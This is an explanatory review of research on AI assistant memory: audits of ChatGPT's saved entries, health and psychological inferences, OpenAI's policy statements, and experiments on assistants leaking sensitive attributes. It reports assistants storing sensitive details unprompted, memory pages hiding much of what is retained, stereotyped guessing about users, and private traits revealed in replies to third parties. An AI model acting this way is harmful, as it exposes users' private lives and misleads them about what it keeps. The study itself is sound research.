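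The 84 per cent figure is the average share of an entry's words that appear somewhere in the comparison text, which includes ChatGPT's own earlier entries. The paper's abstract wrongly presents it as the share of memories that are "directly grounded in user context". For example, the request "Give me bands like Nirvana" contains only one of the three words in the entry "User likes Nirvana". If ChatGPT had earlier saved "User likes hiking", the comparison text would contain all three words and the entry would score 100 per cent, even though the evidence that the user likes Nirvana would be no stronger.

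The researchers also compared meanings by turning each text into a list of numbers and measuring how close the lists were. The average similarity was at least 0.51 in all four comparisons. This method can detect a paraphrase that shares no words with the original, but it can't reliably separate a disclosure from an inference, because a request for bands like Nirvana is also close in meaning to a statement that someone likes Nirvana.

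When given the largest body of text, GPT-4o rated 77 per cent of memory entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logically inferred, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. Two researchers rated 50 entries, ten from each level, and agreed with GPT-4o 93.7 per cent of the time. The average rating rose as GPT-4o was given more text, and most of the rise came from adding the rest of the conversation to the message that triggered the entry. Judging entries by the triggering message alone would therefore make ChatGPT appear to infer much more than it did.

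GPT-4o also saw earlier entries, so it could treat a mistaken entry as evidence for a later one that repeated it. If ChatGPT wrongly recorded a fear of failure in March and again in May, the May entry would look well supported. This seems to have mattered little within a single conversation, since adding the entries already saved there left the average rating at 4.11. Adding memories from past conversations raised the average further, to 4.25. Some of those memories presumably preserved things the user had said, and others may have been old guesses.

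The paper gives no separate ratings for psychological entries, so the 52 per cent can't be treated as a count of inferences. GPT-4o rated 23 per cent of all entries as inferred, weakly supported or unsupported. Even if all of these were psychological, they would make up 44 per cent of the psychological entries. By GPT-4o's ratings, then, between 56 and 100 per cent of the psychological entries were stated or paraphrased. The researchers have both labels for every entry, so they could find the exact figure by cross-tabulating them.

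Some weakly supported entries may come from ChatGPT's replies. One user asked for a more interesting occupation for someone, and for "nothing VR related". ChatGPT recorded that the occupation was now creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. The user's message doesn't mention fashion, so ChatGPT probably suggested it. GPT-4o rated the entry as weakly supported without access to ChatGPT's replies. The entry doesn't show whether the user liked the suggestion.

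Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested this problem on open-source assistants and memory systems. In one scenario, an assistant offers to turn down all future sales pitches. In one version the user accepts, and in another the user ignores the offer and changes the subject. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first case and ask the user in the second. Across four models and four memory systems, the best combination got both cases right in 23 per cent of pairs. In tests of two complete assistants, stored memory sometimes made an ignored offer look like the user's instruction. These were not commercial products, but any system that condenses a conversation into a sentence about the user can fail to preserve who said what.

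### One larger collection, audited twice

Kiran Garimella, who co-wrote the study that predicted age, gender and country from ChatGPT histories, also looked at the memories in about 1,200 donated files. Garimella's 2026 blog post, *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, counts 12,112 entries from 766 people. In September 2026, Zaman and Hoque's *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* reported on 7,051 memory logs, also from 766 people.

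These are almost certainly the same 766 people. Zaman and Hoque used the Clickworker files that Chowdhury and Garimella had collected, and both audits describe a pool of just over 1,200 donors. The two reports therefore can't confirm each other as independent samples would, but the audit by Dash and colleagues is independent of both. The totals probably differ because Zaman and Hoque grouped all the entries from a conversation into one log. That would average 1.7 entries per conversation, close to the 1.9 in the audit by Dash and colleagues.

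Garimella had GPT-5 label the entries and found that about 65 per cent held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the person works. An example is "User wants concise replies, preferably with bullet points." Under Dash and colleagues' definition, this would count as a desire and therefore as psychological, so the two audits may be using different terms for many of the same kinds of entry. Names appeared in 14.6 per cent of Garimella's entries, compared with about 11 per cent in the smaller audit.

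GPT-5 placed 84 entries, or 0.7 per cent, in a highly sensitive group that included mental-health crises, addiction, immigration status, domestic violence and financial distress. These entries belonged to 46 people. The group is much narrower than the GDPR's special categories, so the result doesn't contradict the 7 per cent found by Dash and colleagues. The most sensitive material in the collection included a list of six medicines, most with doses; details of fertility treatment; and a user's belief that they might have antisocial personality disorder. Two entries contained working credentials, one of them a database username and password from a student's homework.

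ChatGPT had also recorded details about people other than the donors. Garimella found identifying information about them in 703 entries from 205 of the 766 donors. The entries included children's names and ages, a spouse's employer and the behaviour of former partners. The people described may never have used ChatGPT and have no memory page where they can find or correct these entries.

For the 577 people with at least three entries, GPT-5 assessed each person's full list. It rated 83 per cent at medium risk of being identified from the combined details, and 2.3 per cent (13 people) at high risk. It also judged that 46 people depended on ChatGPT for mental-health support. GPT-5 inferred this dependence from the full list, so ChatGPT may not have stored it in any single entry. Anyone else who obtains a list of harmless-looking notes can make the same kind of inference.

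Garimella labelled the entries for psychological inferences and for whether the user had stated the content, but he published no figures for either, so the larger collection can't yet show how many psychological entries were guesses. He calls the work a first pass. It took a few hours with AI coding tools, cost less than $10 and may contain errors. He reports spot checks of the medical entries but no systematic comparison with human labels.

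The two audits also differ on how often users asked ChatGPT to remember something. Garimella puts the figure at 0.6 per cent. Zaman and Hoque searched the preceding messages for phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings, and found 4.6 per cent. Both figures still support the first audit's finding that users request very few entries.

OpenAI's mid-2026 help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* nevertheless describes saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". Users may still spot an entry they did not request, because ChatGPT can display a notice when it updates a memory. When Zaman and Hoque tried this themselves, the notice did not always appear.

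### Symptoms and diagnoses

Zaman and Hoque make a stronger claim about health, arguing that ChatGPT's memory turns passing symptoms into "permanent diagnostic traits". If so, writing a memory would involve a large inference, from a cough or a bad week to a lasting condition.

They used Llama 3.3 to sort 179,057 conversations and the 7,051 memory logs into the same seven health categories, or none. The table shows the five largest categories. The first two columns of figures give each category's share of what Llama labelled as health disclosures. The last two, calculated from the paper's counts, give its share of all conversations or all memory logs.

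| Category | Health disclosures in chats | Health disclosures in memory | All chats | All memory logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex or job given as context | 39.6% | 62.3% | 8.4% | 25.6% |
| Diet, exercise, sleep and similar habits | 25.4% | 17.1% | 5.4% | 7.0% |
| Symptoms | 16.0% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Named hospitals, clinics or doctors | 8.6% | 6.5% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| Stigmatised conditions | 8.1% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 1.9% |

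Symptoms and stigmatised conditions each make up a smaller share of health disclosures in memory than in chats. Stigmatised conditions, which include mental illness, HIV and drug use, are the closest category in the table to diagnoses. If ChatGPT regularly turned symptoms into such conditions, stigmatised conditions should make up a larger share in memory than in chats.

These shares are a poor guide, however, because Llama seems to have counted too many memory logs as health disclosures. It gave 41 per cent of them a health label but scored 82 per cent as "no risk", which was reserved for text without personal health data. More than 1,600 logs must therefore have both a health label and a "no risk" score. Most of the excess is probably in the first row. Age or occupation was supposed to count only when a user gave it as context for a medical question, but a memory entry such as "User is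 a teacher" doesn't include the question. In the chats, the labels and scores agree closely.

The last two columns avoid this problem. The share for symptoms still falls, from 3.4 to 1.8 per cent, while the share for stigmatised conditions stays about level. There was roughly one memory log about symptoms for every 49 conversations about them, and one about a stigmatised condition for every 23, so ChatGPT was about twice as likely to keep a stigmatised condition as a symptom. This supports the selection part of the claim. However, a system that followed OpenAI's policy of keeping lasting facts and leaving out temporary ones would also produce this pattern, since depression usually lasts longer than a headache.

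The tables show which details ChatGPT stored, but not whether it turned a user's remark into a diagnosis. They have no category for diagnoses, so if a user mentioned a two-day headache and ChatGPT stored "User has migraines", Llama could classify both as symptoms. The paper also doesn't show any conversation next to the memory that came from it. In its example of a stored symptom, the user "experiences a persistent dry cough, a low-grade evening fever" and breathlessness. The entry has no date, so it could mislead ChatGPT a year later, but it doesn't name a disease. Another entry records treatment for opioid addiction, but the user may have told ChatGPT about it.

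Llama had also replaced identifying details in all the published examples with invented ones, so their exact wording is weak evidence. Zaman and Hoque extracted the user's message before each memory update, so they could test the claim directly by having a doctor compare each message with its entry and count how often the entry named a condition that the user had not.

### What OpenAI says about sensitive details

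When OpenAI announced memory in February 2024, it said it was taking steps to "steer ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive information", such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked (OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024)). In January 2026, the memory FAQ still said that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid proactively remembering such information, according to a screenshot in the audit by Dash and colleagues. The Clickworker donors supplied their files in February 2026, so people in both collections had been using ChatGPT while OpenAI was giving this assurance.

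The audits show that the training did not fully work. Dash and colleagues found special-category data, such as health or religion, in about 144 entries, but they detected a user request before only 84 entries of any kind. Even if all 84 contained special-category data, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 such entries without a request. If users were no more likely to request sensitive entries than others, the number would be close to 140.

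It is harder to tell whether the training had any effect. In the larger collection, Llama put about 3.6 per cent of both the chats and the memory logs in its two highest risk groups, which cover clinical identifiers, stigmatised conditions and named clinics or doctors. An effective filter should have made the share in memory much lower. But conversations that lead to a memory are probably more personal than the average chat, so the share in memory might have been higher without a filter.

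OpenAI has since removed the assurance about training from its help article. The version updated in October 2026 says that "Sensitive information can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT" and advises users who don't want this to choose a temporary chat without personalisation. A copy of another OpenAI FAQ from September 2026, *Your Year with ChatGPT*, still says that ChatGPT "is trained not to proactively remember sensitive information".

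Both statements can be true, since a model may do what its developers trained it to avoid. OpenAI may also have dropped the policy and overlooked an old sentence on a minor page. Either way, the newer wording matches the audits better, but it is less useful to users who want to know whether OpenAI still tries to keep their health details out of memory.

Some people want ChatGPT to remember their health information. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) reports that Wadsworth Kaplan asked ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT drew on her stored health history and recommended a fifth because of lab results she had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. Garimella found his own medications among his stored memories, along with his wife's name, his child's age and his city. These accounts show that ChatGPT keeps such details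 about some people, but they can't show how often, because people are more likely to publish a striking memory than a dull one.

### Beyond the saved list

All three audits examined saved memories, the older system in which ChatGPT writes one entry at a time. No comparable audit appears to exist yet for the profiles that ChatGPT now synthesises in the background. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, described an early version in 2025 as "effectively collecting a dossier on our previous interactions". He gave one user's view of the feature and did not count what such profiles contain.

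Auditors can no longer repeat the earlier method. As far as Zaman and Hoque could tell in September 2026, the file users download from OpenAI does not include the new system's memories. They also found no memory field in their own exports from Claude or Gemini. Researchers would have to ask volunteers to copy their memory summaries, which OpenAI says are incomplete, or question the assistant directly.

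In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) questioned five assistants in June and July 2026. They invented two people, each with 83 attributes such as a blood type, a job history and a favourite food, and chose unusual details that a model was unlikely to guess. In scripted conversations, they mentioned these details while asking for help with everyday tasks, but never asked the assistant to remember them. They then deleted the chat history and left the memory in place. To see what remained, they checked the memory page, asked what the assistant remembered, and asked about each attribute by name. The table shows how many of the 83 attributes each method revealed.

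| Assistant | On the memory page | General question | Specific questions | Any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 67 |
| Replika (a companion app) | 32 | 35 | 40 | 49 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 33 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 28 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 26 |

ChatGPT retained the most, including 91 per cent of the health attributes and all of the preferences, which included psychological characteristics such as introversion. Its memory page showed only half of what the researchers could recover. Some of the hidden details may have come from the deleted chats, since OpenAI warns that deletions take time.

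On average, asking the assistants specific questions revealed 21 percentage points more of the attributes than their memory pages did. Gemini and Copilot account for much of that gap because they displayed no stored details. The average for the other three is about 14 points. Claude's page and its answers revealed the same number of attributes, but at least five of those in its answers were missing from the page. Anthropic has since redesigned Claude's memory, and Google has begun to add a summary page to Gemini, so the results for both may be out of date.

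Jarin and colleagues wrote every attribute into the conversations, so their test shows what assistants keep but doesn't measure what they infer. The ChatGPT accounts also appear to have used the saved list, since the researchers later cleared it through the saved-memories settings. Their results therefore don't fill the gap left by the three audits.

*MemAudit* (2026) tests how much a memory system captures about invented users as they work on ordinary tasks. Each user has a hidden profile that shows only through corrections, constraints, past experiences and repeated behaviour. The study compared memory mechanisms in a controlled setting and did not test commercial assistants. With similar invented users, an auditor could give ChatGPT months of conversations that never state a particular trait, then look for that trait in the memory summary.

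## Whether writing a memory repeats the predictive step

Nobody has yet counted the guesses in the profiles that assistants synthesise in the background, so a comparison between memory and trait prediction has to rest partly on how the two processes work. An invented user, Ruth, makes the steps easier to follow. She is 34, works in an office and has liked 150 pages on Facebook, none of them about health or mood. In March she has three conversations with an AI assistant:

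- On 3 March she asks for a short email telling her manager that she is ill, and adds that she feels bad about missing a meeting.
- On 10 March she says she has woken at four every night that week and asks what might help.
- On 20 March she pastes in her monthly spending and says she needs to save £300 a month.

### One user, two processes

Suppose a model like the one Kosinski and colleagues built puts Ruth's neuroticism one standard deviation above the average prediction. Predictions of neuroticism from Likes correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.30, so on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the best estimate of her score is 53. There is a 95 per cent chance that her score is between 34 and 72, and a 62 per cent chance that it is above the median. The prediction is weak, but anyone using it can tell how weak, as long as Ruth resembles the people the researchers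 tested the model on.

The assistant has better evidence about narrower matters, because Ruth has described them herself. It could store three entries: "User was ill on 3 March", "User woke at four every night in the week of 10 March" and "User wants to save £300 a month." A system that reviewed the conversations together could also write "User's anxiety about work and money is affecting her sleep", which Ruth never said. She may have had flu, woken because of a cough and needed the money for a friend's wedding.

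| Step | Likes model | Assistant's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 150 Likes, none about mood | Three conversations about her own circumstances |
| Link from evidence to conclusion | Weights fitted to other people's Likes and questionnaire answers | None for a plain entry; the language model's general knowledge for the entry about anxiety |
| Result | A score of 53, where the average is 50 | One or more sentences |
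| Check | Questionnaire scores of people left out of the fitting | None, unless Ruth reads the entry and objects |

The assistant needs no knowledge of other people to write the plain entries. To write the entry about anxiety, it has to draw on what usually connects illness, poor sleep and budgeting, much as the Likes model draws on what usually connects pages and questionnaire answers. Writing a memory therefore repeats the predictive step for only some entries. In the audit by Dash and colleagues, GPT-4o rated about three-quarters of ChatGPT's saved entries as stated or paraphrased, so most of them did not involve prediction.

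Even the entry about anxiety differs from a neuroticism score, because it concerns one month of Ruth's life and doesn't rank her against anyone. Most of the psychological entries in that audit recorded desires, which can be more private than traits. For example, "User wants to leave her husband" would expose Ruth far more than a neuroticism score of 53.

### How doubt disappears from an entry

Suppose Ruth had typed "I suppose I might be a bit stressed about money" and the assistant stored "User is stressed about money." The entry leaves out her doubt. Alex Kwon, an independent researcher, calls this factwashing. *FACTWASH* (2026) points out that a check for factual errors would pass such an entry, because the model invented nothing.

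*Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) reports that 55 per cent of memory entries based on conversational hearsay lost the signs that the claim was second-hand or uncertain, compared with 7 per cent of those based on business email. People talking about themselves are not passing on hearsay, so the figure may be different for entries like Ruth's. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two memory tools for developers and found that they turned tentative remarks into flat statements, and that AI agents reading them relied on how confident the wording was rather than on where the claim came from.

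*Explicit, Not Longer* tests whether doubt about a claim is more likely to survive compression if it is explicitly labelled. Kwon wrote 60 claims in two forms, with the doubt either in brackets after the claim or in a labelled field such as "CERTAINTY: rumor". A language model then compressed batches of eight notes into 25 words, or 12 in a harder version. A separate call to the model, which was not given the note's original form, judged whether the stored claim still looked uncertain. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the doubt survived in 30 per cent of the labelled notes and 14 per cent of the bracketed ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56 and 41 per cent. Making the bracketed remark longer did not help.

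Few assistants would need to compress notes this much, so these percentages don't show how often ChatGPT drops a hedge. But they suggest that an assistant could preserve more of Ruth's meaning by storing the claim, its source, her degree of certainty and the date in separate fields. A field marked "hedged" would still describe only how Ruth spoke, not how likely the entry is to be true.

In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) tested their software, which takes in a user's emails, notifications or screenshots and writes statements about the user, each with a confidence score and a record of the evidence. Eighteen people ran 200 of their own emails through it, and each judged ten statements from the complete system. They rated 76 per cent of the statements accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence score.

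The researchers checked the confidence scores with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the statement is right, 0 if it is wrong). Lower is better, and the complete system scored 0.17. Giving every statement 76 per cent confidence would have scored 0.76 × 0.24, or 0.18, so the individual scores added little. Most of the error came from too little confidence in correct statements, which is safer than overconfidence.

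The researchers also tested a version that couldn't search for related earlier evidence. Its statements were about as accurate, at 73 per cent, but its Brier score was 0.36, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering "50 per cent" every time. An untested confidence score beside a memory entry can therefore mislead as much as a statement with no score.

Participants judged the accuracy of the statements about themselves. That works well for a statement such as "is annoyed by notifications from Academia.edu", since the person would know. It works less well for a statement that someone values their privacy, which almost anyone would accept. Showing each participant some statements written about other people would help separate accurate descriptions from ones that people readily accept. Even so, the study shows that a text profile's error rate can be measured. Companies could do this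 for their assistants' memories by asking a sample of users to judge them.

### From an episode to a general statement

The entry "User has trouble sleeping" generalizes from the one week Ruth described. Zhang, Liu and August (2026) examined this kind of error in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*. They had Llama 3.3 extract facts about users from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and from three synthetic datasets. Annotators then accepted each fact, rejected it or marked it as uncertain.

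GPT-5.4 sorted 1,225 uncertain cases by the reason for the uncertainty. In 54 per cent, the model had turned narrow evidence into a general fact, such as concluding from a single translation request that the user "is learning French". Another 20 per cent had no support in the excerpt the annotators saw. In 16 per cent, the model had mistaken the content of a task for information about the user. For example, it credited someone with five years of marketing experience because of a fictional cover letter.

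These percentages describe only the doubtful cases, not everything the model extracted. The annotators agreed only modestly, and they couldn't check with the users. The task also encouraged overgeneralising, because Zhang and colleagues defined a user attribute as a stable, long-term statement that holds regardless of context, so an accurate record such as "Asked for a French translation in May" would not have qualified.

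Many of the errors were easy to repair. The researchers trained a small model on the annotators' judgements and used it to send doubtful facts back for revision or removal. In a test on 250 facts, the acceptance rate rose from 58 per cent to over 90 per cent. An assistant could run a similar check before storing anything, but the check would only test whether the conversation supports an entry, which could still be false of the person.

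A single episode is poor evidence of a trait because people present themselves differently from one situation to the next. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) took three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users, with each user's posts coming from three different forums. They used software to pick out psychological features of each post and had GPT-4o fill in questionnaires as if it had written the post. About 26 per cent of the variation in scores was between people, and the other 74 per cent was between posts by the same person.

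Harry and colleagues attribute the 74 per cent to changing situations, but it also includes measurement error, which may be large. They scored every post by two methods, and the two scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average. They argue that random error would not have produced such similar results across 26 psychological measures, but it could if all the measures were about equally noisy. The practical result for a system that judges people from text is much the same either way, because one post is a poor guide to how the same person will come across in the next.

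More posts help. If 26 per cent of the variation in single posts is stable, the reliability of an average over *k* posts is

0.26*k* ÷ (1 + 0.26(*k* − 1)).

This gives 0.26 for one post, 0.51 for three and 0.78 for ten. Models that predict traits from Likes also benefit from more data, and so could a background process that reads a year of conversations. This is where synthesised memory most resembles prediction from Likes.

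The formula assumes that each post is separate evidence. Ruth's three conversations took place within three weeks, and one bout of flu could explain both the email and the broken sleep. If so, a system that treated the conversations as three signs of anxiety would count the same illness twice and include an unrelated conversation about a budget.

### Systems designed to write traits

Some researchers deliberately build in the generalising step. *PGMem* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that stores four kinds of record: the original exchange, a summary of each stretch of conversation, a state and a trait. A state is a current goal, preference or condition, such as Ruth's week of bad sleep. At regular intervals, the system prompts a language model to infer a long-term trait from the recent conversations.

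The instructions apply what the researchers call the "in general" test. A trait should still be true if someone asks the user about themselves without specifying a time, place or context. The model must not use a one-off event or a momentary feeling, and it can return nothing if it finds no clear pattern. If it followed these instructions, it would store states for Ruth but no trait.

*PGMem* also links each trait to other records, labelling the links as support, contradiction or a change over time. When the assistant needs to answer a question, the system uses the links to calculate a validity score:

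validity = (*S* + *α*) ÷ (*S* + *C* + 2*α*).

Here *S* is the number of retrieved records that support the trait, *C* is the number that count against it, and *α* is a constant that keeps the score at one half when there is no evidence. If *α* is 1, a trait with five supporting records and one opposing record scores 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. That doesn't mean the trait has a 75 per cent chance of being true, because the same language model wrote the records and judged the links, and all five supporting records could come from one bad week.

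Two of the researchers checked 25 links of each kind. They judged 80 per cent of the support links correct, but only 52 per cent of the change links and 36 per cent of the contradiction links. In one mistaken case, the system treated a user's feeling overwhelmed one day and proud on another as a lasting change. A very small language model drew the links, and a larger one would probably do better. The researchers checked only links that the model had drawn, so the results don't show how many contradictions the model missed.

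The design improved the assistant's answers. In the longest version of one test, accuracy on questions about the user fell from 46 to 39 per cent when Choi and colleagues removed the states and traits. However, all the test conversations were synthetic, and the tests scored the answers rather than checking whether the traits were true.

The system built by Shaikh and colleagues generalises when it revises older statements in light of new ones. In the paper's example, the software first writes that the user periodically views ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6 out of 10. It then detects the user sending such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, and again assigns a confidence of 6. It combines the two into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raises the confidence to 10.

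A second episode makes a pattern more likely, but "regularly" and "distracted" go beyond the evidence, and a score of 10 leaves no room for doubt. The user might have sent the recipes because the colleague asked for them. The software keeps the observations behind each statement, so someone who knew to look could find that the pattern is based on two occasions.

Monteiro and colleagues also explicitly targeted traits. Their software sorts its hypotheses about ChatGPT users into six categories: psychometric traits, identity, interests, behavioural patterns, relationships and goals.

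*PACIFIC* (2026) takes the idea further by proposing personality traits as a "compression layer" for an assistant's memory. The assistant would store a trait and use it to predict what the user wants, instead of searching a year of conversations for each relevant preference. In support, the researchers report that a model's accuracy fell from 61.75 to 59.5 per cent when they gave it 25 of a user's preferences instead of 5. The drop is small, and it doesn't show that a stored trait would have worked better. An assistant built this way would make two predictions about Ruth. It would predict a trait from her conversations, then use that trait to predict preferences she never expressed.

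These designs show that developers can choose whether a memory system generalises. The same language model can write "woke at four every night this week" or "is an anxious person", depending largely on whether developers instruct it to record an event or a disposition.

### Patterns learned from other people

When a language model goes beyond what a user said, it has to rely on what it learned about people in general. Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DAIQ* with 212 questions that contained no clue to who was asking, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?" They asked 18 models to work out the asker's gender, race, social class and education, and whether they lived in a city.

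In the paper's example, a model described the person asking about the cruise as white, because white people supposedly take more cruises, and as well off, because cruises cost money. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. The researchers had asked for guesses, so the results don't show that assistants make them unprompted. But a memory system also prompts a language model for statements about a user, and if the user has revealed little, the model may guess in the same way. GPT-5's refusals suggest that developers can train models not to guess.

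The weights in a Likes model come from a known set of people whose answers the researchers collected. Nobody has a comparable record of where a language model learned to associate cruises with being well off, or questions about Linux with being a man.

The guesses are also often poor when they are based on little information. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) had Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, infer seven characteristics of users from single conversations. It did better on gender and English proficiency than it would have by always choosing the most common answer, but slightly or much worse on age, education, marital status, ethnicity and religion.

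The same study found that a model's answers can vary with earlier conversation even when it has no accurate picture of the user. Smaller models' advice on matters such as salaries and benefits depended more on the topic of the earlier conversation than on who the user was. Ruth's assistant could therefore give more cautious advice after a conversation about budgeting without inferring anything about her character.

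### Inference when the assistant answers

An assistant could store only the plain entries about Ruth and still infer later that she is anxious. Suppose she asks in April whether to accept a promotion. The assistant retrieves the entries about illness, sleep and saving, and replies that a demanding job might be too much for her now. If Ruth checked her memory page, she would find no entry about anxiety to correct, because the assistant made the inference while writing the reply.

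*QUMem* (2026) is designed to infer a user's state only when a question arrives, using evidence relevant to that question. This has an advantage over storing a trait because a guess made for one answer need not stay in the profile for years. OpenAI gives a milder example of inference in ChatGPT, which treats "I live near San Francisco" as an implicit preference for local recommendations, although the user has only said where they live.

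*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of what separate entries can reveal together. In one example, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one conversation and a booking code in another. A third conversation contains a public directory entry showing that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. Together, the three reveal that the user is having counselling, which no single conversation does.

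The researchers wrote 288 cases of this kind and ran them through six memory systems. They gave the assistant an ordinary task that didn't require the sensitive fact and a short instruction not to volunteer private information the task didn't need. They counted a case as a disclosure if at least two of three answers stated the whole fact, including the person, the service, the place and the date.

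| What the assistant received | Cases with a disclosure |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 0% |
| Up to five retrieved memories | 5.9% to 13.9%, depending on the memory system |
| The full conversation history | 22.9% |

Because Yang and colleagues designed every case to make a disclosure possible, these rates don't show how often disclosures happen in everyday use. Retrieved memories led to fewer disclosures than the full history, which counts against the idea that summarising conversations always makes them more revealing. But each system had between 1 and 15 cases in which the assistant disclosed the fact when given the memories but not when given the full history.

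Checking entries one by one would not prevent this. When the researchers removed the clues that connected the records, the assistant's disclosures could change even though the service, the place and the date remained visible. Deleting sensitive words isn't enough either. In a test with stored statements about sensitive attributes, such as a diagnosis, *InferPriv* (2026) removed or replaced the words that named each attribute and kept the surrounding facts. Someone could still infer the attribute from the assistants' replies.

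The counselling example differs from prediction in that the records prove the user has an appointment, and the assistant only has to put them together. Ruth's records don't prove that she is anxious, so an assistant that concluded from them that she is would be making the same kind of uncertain inference as a Likes model, but without any measure of how often it is right.

### Note-taking or covert profiling?

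The main evidence for calling memory note-taking is the audit of saved entries, most of which recorded what users had said. OpenAI also compared using the saved-memory system to talking to someone "who took a few notes", but it did so to explain why it was introducing something more capable. The comparison therefore fits the older saved memories better than the synthesised profile. Even for saved memories it is imperfect, because an entry with no date or hedge can misrepresent something the user did say.

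The audits of saved memories don't show that ChatGPT regularly stores traits its users never described, which is the evidence needed to call its memory covert profiling. None of the published audits found an assistant giving its users personality scores, and in the experiments that extract traits, models mostly do so because researchers asked them to. People who call memory covert profiling can still point out that assistants store most entries without a request and may not display everything they use, and that language models can infer traits from enough text.

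Ruth can also read and change much of what an assistant stores about her, whereas someone scored from their Likes may never learn that the score exists. This protects her only if she notices a mistake and objects. In a small study, *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), eight people talked to a support assistant with and without memory. For seven of them, at least one correct inference was about something they didn't recall saying. When the assistant mentioned a personal attribute, most participants' next messages didn't correct it. Some of those mentions were presumably accurate, but the lack of a correction doesn't show whether the user agreed or didn't care.

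Correction also works better for some entries than for others. Ruth knows whether she wants to save £300 a month, but she may not know whether she is more anxious than most people, and her opinion could differ between good days and bad ones. The table lists invented entries about her, ordered by how much they add to what she said, from least to most.

| Entry | What it adds to Ruth's words | What would verify it |
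|---|---|---|
| "On 10 March, user said she had woken at four every night that week." | Nothing | The original message |
| "User wants to save £300 a month." | The assumption that the goal still holds | The original message, then asking Ruth whether it is still her goal |
| "User has trouble sleeping." | A lasting problem, based on one week | Asking Ruth, or a sleep diary kept over several weeks |
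| "User is worried about money." | A feeling, based on a budget | Asking Ruth |
| "User feels guilty about taking sick leave." | A general pattern, based on one missed meeting | Asking Ruth how she felt on other occasions when she was ill |
| "User has insomnia." | A diagnosis | A clinical assessment |
| "User's anxiety about work and money is affecting her sleep." | An emotion and a cause that she never mentioned | Asking Ruth about the anxiety, and a clinical assessment of what is disturbing her sleep |
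| "User is an anxious person." | A trait that holds across situations and implies a comparison with other people | A validated questionnaire with scores from a comparison group, ideally alongside ratings by people who know her |

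## Experiments on what assistants do with stored personal details

Suppose Ruth's assistant has stored "User has insomnia", and a conference organiser writes to ask what kind of hotel room she needs. The assistant replies for her, requesting a quiet room with blackout curtains, away from the lifts. The message doesn't mention insomnia, but the organiser could easily guess it.

Researchers have begun to test what assistants do with stored personal details. Many of the experiments use invented users, so that researchers can plant a diagnosis in an assistant's memory and track where it appears without harming anyone. Researchers can learn from these experiments how assistants behave, but little about how real colleagues or customers would react.

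### Clues in messages to other people

*InferPriv*, an October 2026 study, measures how often an assistant's reply reveals a sensitive attribute that the recipient does not need to know. The researchers invented ten people and gave each a memory of 27 harmless statements about their work, hobbies and shopping. They added three records that pointed to one of ten sensitive attributes, including diabetes, pregnancy, insomnia, Judaism, Islam and financial distress. The assistant then had to answer one of ten routine messages about travel, meals or meetings. After the researchers excluded implausible combinations, such as pregnant men, 950 cases remained. They looked for leaks only where the assistant could complete the task without acting on the sensitive records.

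A second language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, played the recipient, reading the reply and making up to three guesses about the writer's private attributes. Each assistant wrote five replies per case, and the researchers counted a leak if any of the five revealed the attribute. They then subtracted the rate at which the recipient guessed the same attribute when the sensitive records were missing from memory.

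One prompt told the assistant to personalise its reply, and a second also told it not to overshare sensitive information. In the table, "named" means the reply contained a word for the attribute, and "guessed" means one of the recipient's three guesses was right.

| Model | Named, ordinary prompt | Guessed, ordinary prompt | Named, privacy prompt | Guessed, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
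| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

With the privacy instruction, three of the models almost never named the attribute, but the recipient could still guess it in 16 to 25 per cent of cases. The instruction made the replies only slightly less useful. They still met every requirement, such as a scheduling constraint, at least 90 per cent of the time.

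Part of the gap between naming and guessing exists because only a few words counted as naming a trait. For Judaism, they were "Jewish", "Judaism" and "Jew", so a reply that mentioned Torah study counted only as a clue. A reply that said the user would carry insulin on the plane also counted only as a clue. Most people would call both replies disclosures. A request for a low-salt meal is a much subtler hint of high blood pressure, but the overall rates combine obvious and subtle clues.

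The rates are also higher than a single everyday message would produce, because each assistant had five chances to leak and the recipient had instructions to look for private attributes. A busy hotel clerk is unlikely to look for them, but a colleague who already knows the user might need fewer clues.

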